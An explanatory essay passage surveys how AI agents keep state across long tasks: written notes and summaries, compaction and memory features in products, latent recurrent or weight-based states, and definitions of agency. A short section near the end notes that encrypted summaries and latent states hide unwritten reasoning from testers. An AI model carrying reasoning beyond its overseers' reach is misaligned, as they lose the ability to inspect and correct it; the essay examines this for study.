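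MEM1 still did poorly with sixteen questions, answering fewer than two correctly, hardly more than it did with eight. The larger model's prompts peaked at only about 3,800 tokens, so it did not fail because it ran out of context. The other reinforcement learning agents in this comparison had trained on single questions, so nobody knows how well an agent with a full log would do after MEM1's training.

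IterResearch applies a similar design to web research with a 30-billion-parameter model. In each round the model reads the question, a report of its findings so far, and its last action with the result. It then writes some reasoning, a new version of the report and its next action:

state(*t*+1) = (question, report(*t*+1), action(*t*), result(*t*))

The harness discards everything else, including the reasoning, so the prompt stays about the same size and the agent can continue for as many rounds as its operator allows. Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 2 rounds to 2,048 on questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Accuracy rose from 3.5 to 42.5 percent according to the paper's abstract, and from 5.5 to 50.1 percent according to its main text.

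With the highest limit, the agent used about 80 rounds on average. At 3,000 tokens a round, the log would be about 240,000 tokens long. That is too long for the 64,000-token window of the paper's log-based agent, but it would fit in the million-token windows of some current models.

### Guessing what will matter

The main objection to a written state is that it can lose facts that turn out to matter, as in the earlier case of the fragile goods. MEM1 and IterResearch keep only the latest text, so they can lose such facts permanently. *FlowState* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives another example. A user books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. B's price later drops to $160, but switching would still be a mistake, because the $80 fee for cancelling A would bring the total to $240. An agent whose summary contains only "booked A for $200, switch if B is cheaper" will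 switch.

The risk of losing a fact grows each time the agent rewrites the whole state. If each rewrite preserves a given fact with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the fact survives 200 rewrites only about 13 percent of the time. An agent that edits single entries avoids most of this risk, because it leaves the other entries alone.

The usual reply is that the full record can stay in storage. The state then only has to record that something exists and where to find it, and the agent can look up the details. This makes a bad summary less damaging, but the agent still needs a reason to look. In the hotel example, it has to suspect that cancelling might cost money.

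### Notes on a searchable document

StateLM follows this approach for long documents. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained it to manage its own context with a set of tools. The model first measures the document, and if it is too long to read at once, builds a searchable index. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It searches for passages that may bear on the question.
2. It reads one of them.
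3. It writes the useful facts in a notebook stored outside the context.
4. It deletes the passage from its context, along with the message in which it wrote the note.

A short stub marks each deletion. Another tool reports how much room is left, and the model answers once its notes are sufficient. The document stays in storage, so the model can reread a passage if its notes are too thin. On questions about novels, the 14-billion-parameter version took about 19 rounds per question, with four notebook operations and six deletions.

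Training began with demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, which worked through questions about novels and other stories with the same tools and detailed instructions, producing 3,374 runs. The researchers kept the runs with correct answers, removed those that deleted material too late or skipped necessary reading, and split the remaining 2,264 into single steps. Removing some of the most common actions left 35,737 examples. Models of three sizes learned to produce Claude's next step from the context that remained after the deletions.

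The two larger models were then trained with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point. A run lost a full point if it exceeded its limits or ended without a properly formatted answer.

The comparison model in the table below is Qwen3-14B, from which the researchers trained StateLM-14B. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, 128,000-token window | StateLM-14B, 32,000-token window |
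|---|---|---|
| Questions about novels (NovelQA) | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Questions about other long texts (∞Bench) | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Questions about long chat histories (LongMemEval-S) | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| Research over a large document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | 5.5 | 52.7 (128,000-token window) |

Part of the gain on novels comes from being able to read more of the text. The comparison model could read at most 120,000 tokens, so it never saw the end of the longest books. The gains for the two smaller models reached 24 and 25 points when the answer lay between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens into the text. The chat histories averaged about 115,000 tokens, so they would mostly have fit. The ten-point gain there is therefore better evidence that the notes help. On the research test, the comparison model had the same keyword search but no training in managing its context.

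Liu and colleagues also tested MemAgent, a system that reads a text in chunks and rewrites a single memory after each one. With the same window and model size as StateLM, it scored four to six points lower on the first three tests. The gap is consistent with a benefit from being able to return to the source, although MemAgent was also trained differently. StateLM searches by keyword, so it often misses passages that express the same idea in other words.

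### Linked entries from earlier work

FlowState gives an agent the same kind of access to its own past decisions. It divides the state into three parts. The repository, which is outside the model's context, stores every entry in full. The index, which the model always sees, lists an identifier and a short summary for each entry from earlier requests. The active state contains the entries the model has made during the current request and any older ones it has opened.

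Entries come in five types: the user's preferences, observations from tools, properties of particular things, the agent's judgements, and products such as code. An entry can link to others that support it or that it replaces. At each step the model reads the request, the latest tool result, the index and the active state. In a single output it can change entries, ask to open old ones and take an action. It can edit only entries from the current request. To revise an older decision, it adds a new entry that supersedes the old one, so the history of decisions stays intact.

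In the hotel example, the model sees the new price for B and opens its earlier decision to book A. It follows a link from that decision to the cancellation terms, adds $80 to $160 and records a new decision to keep A.

Li and colleagues compared FlowState with an agent that kept its full log, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. Their first benchmark, MemoryArena, has tasks made up of several requests that depend on one another.

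| Task | Fully solved, full log | Fully solved, FlowState | Average progress, full log | Average progress, FlowState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0 of 150 | 8 of 150 | 21% | 43% |
| Group travel | 1 of 270 | 2 of 270 | 3% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 50% | 56% |
| Physics | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 73% | 74% |

The progress scores for shopping and travel show a clear benefit, though neither agent can really do these tasks. In mathematics and physics, the agents' scores differ by only a few problems. The results are more impressive on τ³-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, where the success rate rose from 58 to 78 percent in the airline conversations and from 74 to 82 percent in the shop conversations.

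FlowState used 43 percent fewer tokens on MemoryArena and 41 percent fewer on τ³-Bench. The cost saving may be smaller, since these counts don't distinguish cached from uncached tokens. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so writing down judgements may have given FlowState some of the benefit of a chain of thought. A reasoning model with a full log might narrow the gap.

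The study also includes evidence for the objection. ZipAct, an earlier system that replaces the history with a compact state, did about as well as the full log on progress in mathematics and travel, but worse in shopping and physics. FlowState did better than both, which suggests that a short state works best when the details are stored as well. But FlowState keeps a raw tool result only if some entry refers to it, so the model still has to judge at the time whether the result might matter.

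### How much of the gain comes from the state

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, including the training, the prompt and the tools. IterResearch comes closest to a controlled test. Chen and colleagues trained a log-based agent on the same data and gave it a larger context window. It averaged 36.5 percent over six benchmarks, while IterResearch averaged 49.1. IterResearch still averaged 45.5 without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain most of the gap.

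Better search habits explain more of the difference. When the researchers replaced some of the log-based agent's training data with runs from IterResearch, its average rose to 41.9, even though it still worked from a log. That leaves about four to seven points attributable to the state itself, depending on the version of IterResearch used for comparison.

Maintaining a written state has had mixed results in models that weren't trained to do it. Given only a prompt to work in IterResearch's way, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 12.7 and 19.2 points higher on BrowseComp than they did with a growing log. MEM1's prompt and deletions raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 0.17 to 0.40 correct answers on sixteen-question tasks but made no difference on two-question tasks. On a simulated shopping site, the same prompt and deletions cut GPT-4o's score from 25.5 to 13.8.

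The ability to maintain a state seems to depend on the model. Qwen3-14B, given StateLM's tools and detailed instructions but no training, answered at most 30 percent of the questions about long documents, often because its context overflowed. With the same tools, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did about as well as the trained StateLM-14B, though it also had a larger context window. Special training may therefore matter less as models improve.

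FlowState's ablations, which replace one part of the system at a time, show how much the updating adds. In one version, fixed rules made an entry from the agent's final reply to each request, and the model could still look up old entries and tool results. This version averaged 32 percent progress in shopping, about halfway between 21 percent with the full log and 43 percent with FlowState. In travel, it achieved nearly two-thirds of FlowState's gain over the full log. So at least half of the improvement did not require the model to keep its state up to date as it worked.

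Another version kept every old entry in view. It did slightly better than FlowState on shopping progress (45 percent) but worse on travel (9 against FlowState's 13), and it used more tokens on both. Li and colleagues caution that these tests compare whole mechanisms and do not isolate the effects of single design choices.

An internal test at Anthropic suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing old material. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results from the log improved performance on multi-step search tasks by 29 percent over the baseline. Adding a directory where the model could keep notes raised the improvement to 39 percent, so clearing alone provided about three-quarters of the gain. Search tasks may favour deletion, because an agent can repeat a search to recover lost results but can't recover a promise it has made that way.

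### Compaction and memory in current products

Current products keep a log but add some of these methods. Anthropic offers three. One, described in *Compaction*, has the model summarise the conversation when it reaches a set length (150,000 tokens by default). Under the default instructions, the model should write down anything that would help to continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Developers can replace these instructions, for example to keep variable names in the summary.

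The second method, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clears old tool results or reasoning without summarising them. The third gives the model a directory where it can create, edit and delete files. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the developer's software stores the files, and the model automatically receives an instruction to read the directory first and to assume that its context may be lost at any moment.

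Anthropic suggests that developers of long-running agents combine compaction, which summarizes the context, with memory files that hold whatever must survive the summary. For software projects, it recommends a progress log and a list of features, each of which the agent marks as complete only after testing it end to end. Testing first reduces the risk of false notes, which the agent would take as fact in a later session.

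Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code, where a new session can draw on notes the model wrote in previous sessions as well as the instruction files mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users of the company's consumer products can view, edit and delete what the model remembers about them.

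OpenAI relies more on compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Developers who build their own agents can set a threshold. When the log passes it, the server returns an encrypted item, like the one in Codex, that OpenAI does not intend people to interpret. Developers can keep a copy of the old log, but they can't check what the item preserves from it.

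Google's *Interactions API* can store the conversation on Google's servers, which makes caching more effective. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, developers can still inspect and change the full history, unlike with OpenAI's method. Google's toolkit for building agents also offers compaction. *TIL*, a third-party tutorial, shows it summarising after every five interactions and carrying one interaction over for continuity.

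Whether a summary is readable also affects people who test models. Inspect, the testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save notes before compaction. This warning is on by default when Inspect makes an ordinary summary and off when the provider does the compaction. Testers can compare an ordinary summary with what the model did next, but if the summary is encrypted, they can only observe the model's behaviour, much as they would if the state were stored inside the model.

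## The view that the state should live inside the model

Some researchers want an agent to carry forward a latent state, made of numbers that the model has learned to write and read. This state doesn't have to make sense as language, so it can hold things that are hard to put into words. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory for agents that handle images, sound and video, notes that a caption can miss spatial detail in an image, and that turning experience into text can remove information nobody expected to need.

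A latent state can also be trained more directly. MEM1 learned what to write in its notes from rewards for correct final answers, but a low reward does not identify which note caused the failure. If every operation between the state and the answer is differentiable, backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, can calculate how a small change in any number would have changed the answer. It can then trace an error at the end of a task to the update that lost the relevant fact.

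The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have both made influential proposals for agents with a learned state.

### LeCun's writable world state

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensory input. A world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what would follow from each action. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module rates how bad each predicted outcome is with a single number. A short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. To act, the agent tries out a sequence of actions in the world model, revises the sequence until the predicted cost is as low as possible, and carries out the first action.

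LeCun observes that a typical action changes very little. Moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room affects the bottle and the two rooms, and everything else stays as it was. LeCun therefore proposes a memory with separate entries in place of one long vector that the agent passes along whole. Each entry has a key, which identifies something in the world, and a value *v*, which describes its condition. When something happens, the world model produces a query and a new value *r*. The memory compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights *c* between 0 and 1, and updates each entry:

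*v* ← *cr* + (1 − *c*)*v*

If the query matches no key, the memory adds an entry. Suppose a query about the bottle gives a weight of 0.9 to the bottle's entry and 0.025 to each room's. The bottle's value becomes nine-tenths "dining room" and one-tenth "kitchen", and the write also mixes a little of the bottle's new location into each room's entry. Graded weights make the memory differentiable, but each write slightly blurs the stored values.

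The reasoning about the bottle also supports editing single entries in a written state, as FlowState does, and it doesn't require the entries to be numbers. With LeCun's version, backpropagation can also train the whole system, including the choice of what to write.

LeCun's more recent work is mostly about what a state should leave out. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without mentioning the position of a single molecule. LeCun wants networks to find such descriptions themselves, through a method called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). An encoder turns each observation *x* into a representation *s*, and a predictor works only with representations:

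*s*(*t*) = Enc(*x*(*t*))

predicted *s*(*t*+1) = Pred(*s*(*t*), action)

Training brings the prediction close to the encoding of what actually comes next. An encoder could make this easy by producing the same numbers for every input, so training also has to push it to keep as much information as it can. LeCun was still arguing against the alternative of predicting every pixel in a September 2026 talk covered in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

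This is a principled way to decide what to keep, but it suits some agents better than others. A robot can ignore the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. An office agent often needs details that nobody could have predicted, such as an order number, and training an encoder this way favors dropping them.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. He holds that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), he also doubts that a system is truly an agent if it cannot foresee the results of its actions. The same article describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when forced to detour, which suggests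 that it had learned the directions without learning the map.

But that model had seen only directions. Zhu points out that ordinary text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so predicting it may teach a model a lot about how the world changes. LeCun also accepts that a language model does a kind of search when it generates many candidate answers and another network picks the best. These arguments mainly concern the world model, but an agent also needs a world state.

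### Sutton's subjective state

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) looks for an account of decision-making that psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and AI could share. The account centres on what Sutton calls the subjective state, a summary of the agent's experience that helps it choose actions and predict what will follow. The state is subjective because it depends on what the agent has observed and done, and it need not correspond to how the world works. The agent updates this state through a component Sutton calls perception.

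Sutton holds that perception should generally compute the new state from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation, "without revisiting the lengthy history of prior observations and actions". This keeps the update fast, which matters because an agent cannot react until it has updated its state and chosen an action. Both have to finish well within one time step.

Sutton's definition of state is broad enough to include a probability distribution over hidden situations, the activity of a recurrent network, or the last four frames of a video game together with the latest action. A page of notes would also count. More of the case for a learned state comes from *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022). It calls for agents that learn on every time step for as long as they run, with no separate training period, because the world is far more complex than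 the agent and keeps changing. Under this plan, experience can change every part of the agent, including the rule that updates its state.

Current language models, whose weights stay fixed in use, are far from this. But Sutton and colleagues call perception perhaps the least understood part of their own design. They have examples of hand-designed updates, such as the belief-state calculation, but they consider how an agent should learn its own update an open question.

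### Fixed-size recurrent memory

Some latent states are already in wide use, in the form of layers that carry a matrix of numbers from token to token. In the simplest version, linear attention, the layer computes a key *k* and a value *v* for each token and adds their product to the matrix *M*. It reads the memory by multiplying *M* by a query. The delta rule, on which Gated DeltaNet is based, first checks what the memory already returns for that key and writes only the difference:

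linear attention: *M* ← *M* + *vk*ᵀ

delta rule: *M* ← *M* + β(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ

Here β controls how strongly the layer writes. A memory of two numbers is enough to show the difference. Suppose parcel A has the key (1, 0) and is on shelf 5, so the memory becomes (5, 0). Parcel B, with the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), then goes on shelf 2.

| | Memory after both writes | Answer for A (correct: 5) | Answer for B (correct: 2) |
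|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.4, −0.8) | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The delta rule stores the latest fact correctly, but doing so changes the older value from 5 to 4.4. If the two keys had been at right angles, neither write would have affected the other. But a two-dimensional memory has room for only two keys at right angles, so storing a third parcel would interfere with at least one of the first two. Real layers have many more dimensions, but they still can't hold more keys at right angles than they have dimensions.

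Other designs carry a few vectors instead of a matrix. As Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, explains, the Recurrent Memory Transformer divides a long text into segments and passes special memory tokens from each segment to the next:

memory(*i*+1) = Transformer(memory(*i*), segment(*i*))

AutoCompressors use a similar method, summarising earlier segments as vectors that the model reads in front of later ones.

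Some of the largest models, such as Kimi K3, now use recurrent layers. But their memory normally resets with each new sequence, so these layers give an agent a more compact way to read its log but don't replace it.

### Memory that learns during use

The delta rule has another interpretation. Suppose one treats *M* as a tiny model whose job is to return the value *v* when given the key *k*, and measures its error as

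loss = ½‖*Mk* − *v*‖²

The gradient of this loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ. A step of size β in the opposite direction gives exactly the delta rule. The layer therefore trains a small model as it processes the text, taking one gradient step per token.

Test-time training makes this explicit. In place of a matrix, the memory can be a small neural network with weights *W*, which improve by a gradient step on each token or group of tokens:

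*W* ← *W* − η∇loss(*W*)

The text supplies both the keys and the values, so no human has to label anything. Ordinary training beforehand determines how the layer computes them and sets the small network's initial weights. A network can store more complicated associations than a matrix of the same size, but it requires more computation per token.

Titans, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, adds momentum and forgetting:

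*S* ← η*S* − θ∇loss(*W*)

*W* ← (1 − α)*W* + *S*

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient. The running term *S* carries part of that gradient over to the next few updates, so the memory also stores what comes right after an unexpected token more strongly. The factor α makes old contents fade. The model computes η, θ and α from the text, so it can keep more from some passages than from others.

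During use, these methods update only the weights of a small memory inside the model. In the standard designs, these weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each sequence.

### Updating the main weights

One can also let experience change the main weights, which would let an agent get better at its work as well as remember facts about it. Sutton and colleagues begin with about the simplest possible case, a linear formula that predicts a number *y* from several inputs. After each example, it corrects every weight in proportion to the error:

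*w*(*i*) ← *w*(*i*) + α(*i*) × (correct *y* − predicted *y*) × *x*(*i*)

Each weight has its own step size α(*i*), which the system also learns. Inputs that keep proving useful get large step sizes, and irrelevant inputs get small ones. Sutton and colleagues write that even here, researchers have not definitively settled some essential questions.

The difficulty is much greater in a language model, where the same weights take part in many unrelated skills. A step that improves the model on today's work can damage what it learned last year, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A typical remedy adds a penalty for changing weights that old tasks depend on:

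loss = loss on new data + λ Σ *F*(*i*)(*w*(*i*) − old *w*(*i*))²

*F*(*i*) estimates how much the model's earlier performance relied on weight *i*. A strong penalty protects old skills but leaves the model less room to learn new ones.

Another approach keeps the original weights fixed and generates a small set of changes to add to them. Haq's review of this work includes Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into such changes in a single pass. An agent needs these changes to update when new information arrives, and Doc-to-LoRA's do not. Code2LoRA, from 2026, comes closer to this. One version keeps a recurrent state, updates it after each set of edits to a software project, and uses it to adapt a model that writes code.

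### What lasts between sessions

| Latent state | What the update changes | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | A matrix in each layer | One sequence |
| Memory tokens | A few vectors | One sequence, across its segments |
| Test-time training and Titans | The weights of a small memory network | One sequence |
| Continual weight updates | The main weights | Across sessions, until later training changes them |

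These lifetimes are mostly a matter of convention. All of these states are numbers, so a harness could save any of them to disk and load them the next day. It is harder to train a model to make good use of a state carried through hundreds of sessions. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, find that most latent reasoning methods still work within one sequence. One of their examples is Coconut, which reasons through hidden vectors instead of written steps but does not keep them for the next interaction.

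### A state that adapts a frozen model

Haq's own system, Recursive SALM, was built to carry a state from one interaction to the next. It surrounds a frozen language model with a small state *z* and three trained components. The write component turns the state into a temporary change to the model, and the adapted model answers the current query. The read component then uses the unadapted model to encode the query and its answer as a vector *e*. The transition combines this vector with the old state:

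write: change(*t*) = *G*(*z*(*t*))

read: *e*(*t*) = *E*(query(*t*), answer(*t*))

transition: *z*(*t*+1) = *F*(*z*(*t*), *e*(*t*))

The transition is a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that keeps part of each number in the state and replaces the rest, much as LeCun's memory mixes old and new values. For the write component, Haq settled on what the paper calls gated LoRA. Each affected weight matrix receives an addition of the form

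Δ*W* ∝ *A* · diag(tanh(*Gz* + *c*)) · *B*

The matrices *A* and *B* contain 43 directions in which the weights can change. Training fixes these directions once, and the state only determines how far the weights move along each.

Haq tested the system on a guessing game, using GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and a state of 64 numbers. Each round has a secret number from a fixed list. The model receives clues one at a time, such as that the number is even or that it lies between 21 and 34, and then must name the number. The earlier clues never appear in the prompt, so they can influence the answer only through the state. Training scored only the final answer and backpropagated the error through the whole round. The baseline was the same frozen model with about as many trained parameters, but it read all the clues at the end.

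| Clues | Possible numbers | Correct with the state | Correct with the full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| 8 | 16 | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 16 | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 8 | 32 | 73.4% | 94.2% |

With 16 possible numbers, the state trailed the transcript by 4.0 to 4.4 points, and the gap did not grow as the number of clues increased from 4 to 16. With 32 possible numbers, the gap grew to 20.9 points. Haq did not jointly tune the two systems' learning rates, which differed, so differences of a few points are less certain than the 20.9-point gap.

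The model relied on its state. When Haq replaced the state after the first clue with one from a different round, accuracy fell to between 20 and 31 percent. The model still placed most of its probability on numbers that fitted the later clues of the original round, so it was combining evidence from the other round with the new clues, as a belief update should.

The model with a persistent state did much worse when rounds were longer than those it had trained on. Models trained on three clues and a question answered 82.3 percent of such rounds correctly. Haq then lengthened the rounds to eight turns by adding clues after a first clue that was essential to the answer. Accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, while the transcript reader's accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 84.3 percent. When the added clues were redundant, the persistent-state model stayed within six percentage points of the transcript reader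 for up to twelve turns. Longer rounds therefore seem to overwrite information that isn't repeated. This matters for agents because nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take, and users often give an important instruction only once.

Haq compared seven ways to connect the state to the model and found that the choice made a large difference. Gated LoRA averaged 88.4 percent on a small test, and its worst training run reached 84 percent. The other six each had at least one bad run. One of them reached 94 percent in its best run but only 34 percent in its worst, which is about what a constant guess would score. A memory can therefore look poor only because the model hasn't learned to use it.

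The evidence for ordinary language is weaker. In an earlier version with reworded clues, the system learned its training examples but did poorly on new wordings. In a preliminary reading-comprehension test, removing the state hurt performance badly, but replacing it with the state from a different passage made almost no difference. The state apparently helped with the task in general but carried little information about the passage.

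### A state that carries a distribution

Clues in Haq's main game are always true. Most evidence in real tasks is less reliable, so the right conclusion is a set of probabilities. In a second game, the model has to identify one of four numbers, 19, 44, 90 or 93, from three yes-or-no answers that are each correct with probability 0.8. Suppose the answers are that the number is even, that it is above 60, and that it is not above 91. Multiplying 0.8 for each answer that fits a number and 0.2 for each that doesn't gives:

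| Number | Product | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.05 |
| 44 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.73 |
| 93 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.05 |

The best guess is 90. A model that is 95 percent sure of 90 makes the same guess but is badly overconfident. That overconfidence would matter to an agent deciding whether to check again before acting.

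Haq compared a single state with a set of four states, called particles. Each particle adapts the language model in its own way and so gives its own probability for each answer that arrives. The system then reweights the particles:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the particle gave to the observed answer

Its final prediction is the weighted average of the four particles' predictions. KL divergence measures how far a prediction is from the exact probabilities, with zero for a perfect match. It was 0.009 nats for the particles, 0.042 nats for the single state, and 0.411 nats for a prediction that gave all four numbers equal probability.

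The particles' behavior after training explains the gap. Each particle stood almost entirely for one of the four numbers, and new answers changed the weights while the particles hardly moved. The reweighting rule is the correction step of the belief update, so the particle system had the right arithmetic built in. The single state had to learn to approximate that arithmetic through its movement, and its probabilities ended up somewhat too extreme. It still picked a number with the highest exact probability in 99.8 percent of tests, compared with 100 percent for the particles.

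The conditions were very favourable to the particles, because there were four of them for four numbers and Haq trained both systems on the exact probabilities, which nobody has in a real task. In an earlier experiment with differently worded evidence, four particles trained without those probabilities were 0.197 nats from the right answer, and training with the probabilities reduced this to 0.108. With eight numbers and four particles, training without the exact probabilities closed only 44 percent of the distance between a uniform guess and the right answer. The result shows that a latent state can express a calibrated belief, but it is weak evidence that an agent would learn one from experience.

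### How much a small state can hold

A fixed-size state cannot keep everything from a history that grows without limit, but Haq's model failed long before it reached its storage limit. Recording which of 32 numbers are still possible takes 32 bits, and the model's state had 2,048 (64 values at 32 bits each). The errors came from updating the state. The model put 0.96 of its probability on numbers that were still possible after the first clue, but only 0.73 after the eighth, a loss of about 4 percent per step. With eight possible numbers instead of 32, the total fell only from 1.00 to 0.97.

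A larger state might lose less information, but Haq did not vary the size in the main game. Longer training did not help in the one run where Haq tried it. Storing exact records also seems to be a poor use of a latent state, and a system could instead keep order numbers and quotations in a log, much as StateLM keeps its document.

### Training over long spans

A model can learn that a fact from the first step matters at the thousandth only if a training signal connects the two. Backpropagation computes that signal by multiplying one factor for each update in between. If each factor is 0.99, the signal after a thousand updates is about 0.00004 of its original strength, and if the factors are above 1, it can grow out of control. Training also has to store or recompute the intermediate results for every step. Engineers often cut the calculation off after a set number of updates, but then the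 model gets no training signal for keeping a fact longer than that. Haq's rounds, at 16 clues or fewer, were short enough to avoid the cut-off.

Each family of methods solves part of the problem. Many recurrent layers use updates simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes training on long sequences practical but limits the kinds of state they can track. Test-time training provides a learning signal at every token, so the memory can learn before the task ends. Sutton and colleagues use eligibility traces, fading records of how much each weight contributed recently, so that a later error can correct several earlier steps at once.

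None of these lets a model predict that a supplier's remark about fragile goods will matter in three weeks. A language model that writes notes has an advantage because it was trained on a lot of text about deliveries and customers, and can guess that fragility is worth recording. A latent update could in principle use the same knowledge, since Haq's read component starts from the language model's representations, but the poor results on reworded clues suggest that it does not do so automatically.

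### A separate state for every user

Language models are affordable partly because many users share the same weights. A chip can load the weights once and use them for a whole batch of requests. A seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so storing a personal copy for each of a million users would take 14 petabytes. The chip would also have to load different weights for each user in a batch.

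This is a strong objection to continually training all the weights for each user, but not to small states. Haq's state takes up 3.3 kilobytes, or 3.3 gigabytes for a million users. All users can share the matrices *A* and *B*, and only the settings between them differ for each user. Larger models would probably need larger states, but a key-value cache is also specific to each user, and it grows with the log.

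So far, the saving is only in storage. Haq's system took 6.4 to 8.2 times as long to answer as the one that read the transcript, because it had to encode each clue separately and apply the adaptation. The transcripts were very short, and Haq did not test whether longer ones would change the comparison.

Replacing the model is another problem, because a latent state can be used only by the model trained with it. A provider could keep each user's log and run it through the new model to rebuild the state, but that takes computation, and the latent state would never fully replace the log.

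### States that people cannot read

Before people can correct an error in a latent state, they have to find out what its numbers represent. Haq trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover parts of the first clue from later states. In the games with 8 or 16 possible numbers, it scored at least 0.84 after every update, where 0.5 would be chance, and with 32 it fell to 0.72. So the later states still held the information in a fairly accessible form. But a probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect, and here they had the correct label for every state. No one has such labels for a plan or a misunderstanding that an agent has formed over weeks of work.

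The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so visible reasoning is already becoming a less complete guide to what models do. A persistent latent state could carry the results of unwritten reasoning forward for weeks. It could also carry the kind of lasting counter that worried the engineer who debated Demski.

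Some designs would be easier to inspect than others. LeCun's memory has a separate entry for each thing in the world, so investigators would at least know which entry to examine for the bottle. In Haq's game with noisy answers, one can work out which number each particle stands for and read the system's belief from their weights. But training produced that arrangement in a game with four possible answers, and a state that describes a whole software project is unlikely to separate into parts that are as easy to interpret.

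Investigators can also experiment on a state without understanding it. If the update involves no randomness, the history determines the state, so they can replay a log with one observation removed and see how the agent's behaviour changes. This can show that a particular message led to a particular action, but only if someone kept the log and the investigators suspect the right message.

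## What agency is taken to require

The three views described so far differ on where an agent should keep its state. Some people make the more basic claim that a system without a persistent state isn't an agent at all, however well it performs. Whether they are right depends partly on what "agent" means, and the main definitions have quite different requirements.

### Achieving goals

AI researchers tend to define agents by what they do. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes several such definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes adds that an agent tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Mathematical work often uses a stricter definition, in which an agent is a policy that reliably achieves the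 goals it is given.

None of these mentions memory. A thermostat that turns off the boiler at 20 degrees needs only the current reading to achieve its goal. Harder tasks may require a state, but then the requirement comes from the task. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a controller that reacts only to its present input cannot detect a condition that shows up only in the order of events. But if the controller can move, it can sometimes turn such a task into one it can solve, because its position reflects what has happened so far. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, worked similarly.

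Some definitions of agency involve time. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser require an agent to pursue its own agenda over time and to affect what it will sense later. A single model call that answers a question doesn't do this. A coding agent arguably does, because its edits change the files it reads next, though one can dispute whether the agenda is its own.

### Being predictable as an agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can calculate from its physical make-up, assume that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks, or treat it as a rational agent. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional strategy, is to work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On his view,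 any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs. He applies the strategy to people, chess computers and clams, and more modestly to thermostats.

The strategy's rule for attributing beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience to date has made available, so the rule involves memory. If someone watched a gun being loaded, nobody will accept that they didn't know it was loaded. An agent that read a supplier's message on Monday and acts on Thursday as though it hadn't is hard to predict with this rule. Dennett allows for some forgetting, but an agent that often lost important facts would fit the strategy badly.

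It doesn't matter where the agent keeps those facts. Dennett warns against assuming that beliefs are like sentences stored in the head, so a log that the model rereads is as good as a latent state if it leads to the same behaviour. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that Dennett's intentional stance is the best tool for explaining what language models do. Compacting the log makes the stance harder to use, because anyone predicting the model's behaviour has to know which facts survived.

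### Maintaining itself

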